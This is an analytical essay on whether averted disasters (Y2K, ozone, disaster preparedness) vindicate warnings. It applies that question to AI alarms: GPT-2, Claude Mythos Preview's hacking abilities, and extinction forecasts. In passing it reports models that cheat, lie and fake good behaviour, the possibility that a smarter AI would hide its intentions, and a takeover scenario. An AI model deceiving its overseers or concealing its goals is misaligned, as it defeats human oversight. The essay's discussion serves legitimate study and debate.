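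The defenders in effect argue that 0.8 is too high for a country like Italy. If Italy depended less on computers or used other people's fixes, its chance of disaster might have been only 0.3 even if the hazard was real. Calm in Italy would then lower the chance that the hazard was real to 41 percent, which is only weak evidence against it. But many places were unprepared. If ten of them each had an independent 0.3 chance of disaster, calm in all ten would lower the figure to about 3 percent. The true figure would be higher because many of them relied on the same imported fixes and so were not fully independent, but it would still be hard to believe that a general collapse had been likely.

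The evidence shows that the date fault was real and that some large systems needed repair before 2000. The predicted collapse of power, transport and trade was a false alarm, at least for countries that made a late and partial effort. Nobody knows how much of the money was wasted, because neither the American nor the Australian government properly studied the costs and benefits afterward.

The waste may have been large. Quiggin pointed out that a manager who skipped the repairs risked blame and lawsuits if anything failed, while one who overspent could always say that the spending had worked. In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers afterward, 63 percent said Y2K had been mostly hype. They were right about embedded chips but unfair to the people who fixed the laboratory software.

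### The ozone layer

The ozone layer is a much stronger example of an averted disaster. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up to the ozone layer. Sunlight there would break the CFCs apart and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone without being used up, so a single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

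Scientists could test each of these steps, and laboratory work confirmed the reactions. In 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic stations had fallen by roughly a third, a loss that no model had predicted. Two years later, NASA flew aircraft into the ozone hole and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction, was highest. By then part of the harm had visibly occurred, which never happened with Y2K.

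The response is also easy to trace to the warning. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, citing the risk to ozone. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They first agreed only to halve production of the main CFCs, then later amended the treaty to end it. Every country has ratified the protocol. Molina and Rowland's forecast was conditional too. It described what would happen if industry kept releasing the gases.

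All countries share one atmosphere, so nobody can look for an unprepared country that escaped harm, and scientists have used models instead. *What would have happened to the ozone layer...?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3 percent a year without regulation. In the simulation, 17 percent of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020, and 67 percent by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell to nearly zero by 2058. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern midlatitudes.

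The later figures depend heavily on the assumption of steady growth. At 3 percent a year, production doubles about every 23 years, and people would probably not have let this continue for decades as the sun became dangerous, even without a treaty in 1987. Estimates for nearer dates need less guesswork. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015, using the weather that actually occurred, that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013.

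Measurements since then fit the account. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In a 2022 assessment, scientists projected that if current policies continued, ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment is due in 2026. A single small hole is weaker evidence than the long decline in chemicals, and WMO (2025) attributed part of the low ozone loss in 2024 to natural variation.

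### Do voters reward prevention?

People may give little credit to whoever paid for preparation if they can't see the harm it prevented. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American elections. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of damage from storms, floods and other disasters and of federal disaster spending in the three years before each vote. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a county's steady preference for one party would not distort the result, and they removed national swings.

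Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run. These are averages for projects the government chose to fund, and additional projects would probably prevent less damage per dollar. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

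This pattern fits the preparedness paradox, but it may have another cause. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. When relief money went to shared needs such as clearing debris, the governing party gained no votes, although anyone could see the damage. Almost all preparedness spending also went to shared projects, so voters may have preferred money paid to them. The study can't separate that preference from a failure to imagine the flood that didn't happen.

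Voters may also value prevention more than their votes suggest. A 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, summarized in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that legislators typically underestimate public support for preparedness. If so, politicians who explained what their flood defenses were for might get more credit than those in Healy and Malhotra's data. Project Impact, a federal program of the late 1990s, may be an example. It gave communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters and deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favorable to the party in counties with the program than in others, though Healy and Malhotra cautioned that other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

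## Can AI warnings use the same defense?

People who warn about AI already face the same charge Ehrlich did. In late 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, told a panel of AI experts that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem." He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world."

AI warnings drew the same charge in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial on the opinion site Issues & Insights, compares Coxon to Ehrlich and quotes Ehrlich as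 saying in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year "will be starving to death" over the next ten years.

Ehrlich said what would happen, while Coxon said what AI's builders believe could happen. The editors shortened Coxon's statement to "AI can kill us all" in their opening quotation, though they gave his actual words further down. Coxon's decade also isn't over yet, whereas Ehrlich's ended in 1980.

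In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other alarms, and calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. But a list of failed alarms can't show how often alarms fail, and Lewis leaves out the warning about the ozone layer, which was correct. He also makes a doubtful choice in counting a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions as a failure. He says Covid killed 7 million people, but that is roughly the number of deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

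Two other critics that autumn objected mainly to the forecasters and their remedies. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he added that the industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Lind argued in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) that existing law, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers. Ball is right that a job at Anthropic doesn't make someone a good forecaster. But commercial motives don't explain every warning. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. Lind's approach suits fraud and defective products, where courts can punish a company afterward, but it would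 do little about a disaster that killed everyone.

### What defenders answer

Programmers fixed the Y2K fault in some large systems, and this is the usual reply when AI warnings are compared with Y2K, but it doesn't fully explain why countries that did little also had few problems. A better reply is that programmers knew how to fix Y2K, whereas there is no agreed method for making an AI behave as intended if it is much smarter than people. This is a reason to worry more about AI, but it also makes the defense harder to use later, because anyone who says "we fixed it" will have to show what the fix was.

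Defenders also point out, correctly for the best-known warnings, that critics rarely cite a dated forecast of an AI catastrophe that has failed. Hinton's 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years, for example, runs until 2043. Some campaigners did ask for strict rules too early. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed requiring outside audits of models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, and requiring developers to pause if they could not prove such a model trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that line, and no catastrophe followed. Many people will hear such a proposal as a prediction of disaster, though it isn't one. A movement that gives few dates will also have few failed forecasts, whether or not its warnings are right.

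In *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept part of the charge. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early and that others correctly dismiss it, which makes the alarm hard to raise again once the technology has improved. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. If they are right, false alarms do harm even when the underlying danger is real.

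Loeb draws a different lesson from Y2K, about dependence. By the 1990s, utilities, banks and hospitals relied on software that stored years as two digits. He asks which technical standards adopted today for efficiency could cause similar trouble in thirty years. Even people who refuse to use AI may come to depend on it through their bank or telephone company. Loeb grants that no one can tell from Y2K whether AI will end the world. His warning is easier to act on than one about extinction, because engineers can list the systems that rely on AI and test what happens when it fails.

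### GPT-2 and the pause letter

The four tests for the famine warnings are whether the hazard was real, whether a response removed it, whether the warning caused that response, and whether the forecast allowed for one. Applied to AI, these tests give different results for past alarms about particular models, current warnings about hacking, and warnings of extinction.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Newspapers reported that the company thought the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full one in November. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

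OpenAI had warned only of possible misuse, so its forecast allowed for a response, and its concern clearly caused the delay. But the delay probably doesn't explain the lack of harm. Two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, and no wave of fake news followed. As with Italy in 2000, the case without protection is the most informative, and it suggests that this particular model posed little danger.

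In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab agreed, so nobody can say the pause averted a disaster. The signatories gave no date for a catastrophe, so they have no failed forecast to excuse. Events since then show that the world could get through those six months without a pause, but they are much weaker evidence about the signatories' larger worry, that companies were building powerful systems faster than anyone was learning to control them.

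### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because the danger was specific and evidence is still coming in. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public and started a program called Project Glasswing, which gave access to selected organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar.

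Experts disagreed about how much of the hazard was new. By late May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described the early fears as looking exaggerated. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism over the model, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

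The most complete review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Using about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. The lead was mostly in writing exploits, the code an attacker needs to take advantage of a flaw after finding it.

Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

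The response has removed only part of the hazard. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, or 6 percent (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of fixes "weird" and objected to Anthropic's secrecy (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). A plausible explanation, given in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is that many of the reports were recent and the software's maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked the company to slow down. Firms repairing their own products moved faster, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. VulnCheck, a security company, later cited a total of 421 open-source fixes.

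The restriction could only delay wider access. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards against misuse. Later that month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent action. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users.

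On 3 November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the number of flaws coming to light (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This shows that AI-assisted hacking is a real hazard, but not that withholding Mythos Preview prevented any attacks, since these attackers managed without it.

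Comparing repaired systems with unrepaired ones would provide better evidence. Anthropic has made part of this possible by publishing a cryptographic hash of its report on each finding before releasing the report itself. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from the full report but nobody can use to reconstruct it. Once Anthropic releases the report, outsiders can check that it matches the hash and so confirm what the company had found when it published the hash.

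The precaution mattered if attackers with similar models find the same flaws and break into only the systems whose owners had not installed the fixes. It mattered little if such models become common and attackers still ignore the unrepaired flaws. Other people do find some of the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 18 that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so Anthropic's warning did not cause those 18 repairs.

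### Extinction

The periods covered by AI extinction warnings have not ended yet. Coxon's runs to the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years above 10 percent, according to Ball. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Pinker (2026) noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three.

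Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like present methods and understanding. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, and nobody has built it. Human survival so far therefore neither refutes their claim nor shows that their warning worked.

If someone builds superintelligence and people survive, that will count more against forecasters who were more confident of disaster. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster and a skeptic who puts the risk at zero are equally likely to be right. If the forecaster put the risk at 10 percent, survival lowers the forecaster's chance of being right from 50 to 47 percent. That chance falls to 40 percent if the forecaster said one in three, and to 5 percent if the forecaster said 95 percent. Survival would therefore count heavily against Yudkowsky and Soares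 and hardly at all against Hubinger, unless the builders had used methods very different from today's.

Nobody wants to test the warnings by waiting to see whether people die, so early signs matter. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the signs will be clear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, and that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Yet they also count current models that cheat, lie and fake good behavior as warning signs. If such behavior makes their claim more likely, its absence must make the claim less likely. They could answer that a cleverer model would hide its intentions, which may be true, but then they need to name some other observation that would change their minds.

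### How to make a warning testable

Suppose AI has caused no catastrophe by 2040. People who warned of one may say their warnings prevented it. If a catastrophe had happened, they would have said they were right. They could also credit their warnings if the danger had never existed, so this defense can excuse any failed forecast.

The defense can still be true in some cases despite this objection. Molina and Rowland could use it because they had described a mechanism that other scientists could check before the worst harm occurred. People who warn about AI can put themselves in a similar position by stating in advance the condition under which they expect harm, the date by which they expect it, the signs that should come first, and the result that would count against them.

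Critics have already asked for some of this. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) complained that AI warnings aren't specific enough, and Forlini objected that Coxon had not told people what to do. Coxon did give a condition when he spoke to Fox News. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* summarized him as saying that self-improving AI might be able to take over the world by the end of 2030 unless companies slow down.

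Warnings with distant dates are less useful. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting to argue that predictions more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. Official warnings can cover much shorter periods. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment in resilience. If November 2028 passes with no such attack and little new investment, that warning will have been wrong.

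The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 does fairly well by this standard.

| A testable warning needs | What the update offers | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Whether, say, a three-month pause at one company is "substantial" |
| A date | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027; a 35–65 percent chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | Which tasks count as "virtually all" |
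| Early signs | An estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab | Whether outsiders can check the lab's internal evidence |
| A result that counts against it | The end of 2027 without such AI and without a slowdown | How much one miss should count |

For a rough answer, we can compare an author who gave the broader milestone a 65 percent chance with a skeptic who gave it 5 percent. If 2028 begins without such AI, the odds shift toward the skeptic by a factor of 2.7 (95 divided by 35). If the AI arrives in time, they shift toward the author by a factor of 13. Critics should score each version of the forecast separately, because the group has changed its dates. Before this update, even the author who expected AI to replace the best researchers soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

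But these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will kill anyone. If the forecasters are right about the dates, people should take their next dates more seriously. The extinction warning would still need its own early signs and a result that would count against it.

### Warnings that bring on the danger

A warning can also help cause what it predicts. Fear of someone else's AI can persuade people to build their own. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." They announced OpenAI that December. Coxon instead uses the danger of an arms race to argue for international cooperation, so the same fear can be a reason to race or to cooperate. Companies also had commercial reasons to race, and nobody has measured how much the warnings contributed.

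There is better evidence about what models learn from text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of documents. Models trained on more text about AI misbehaving chose harmful or deceptive actions more often in tests. Extra text about AI behaving well cut the rate of such choices from 45 percent to 9 percent. Further training of the kind companies use to make chatbots helpful weakened both effects but did not remove them. These models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the added documents were synthetic, so real warnings could affect a model like Claude quite differently. If the effect carries over, people can still publish warnings, because developers can filter them out of the training data or add examples of AI behaving well.
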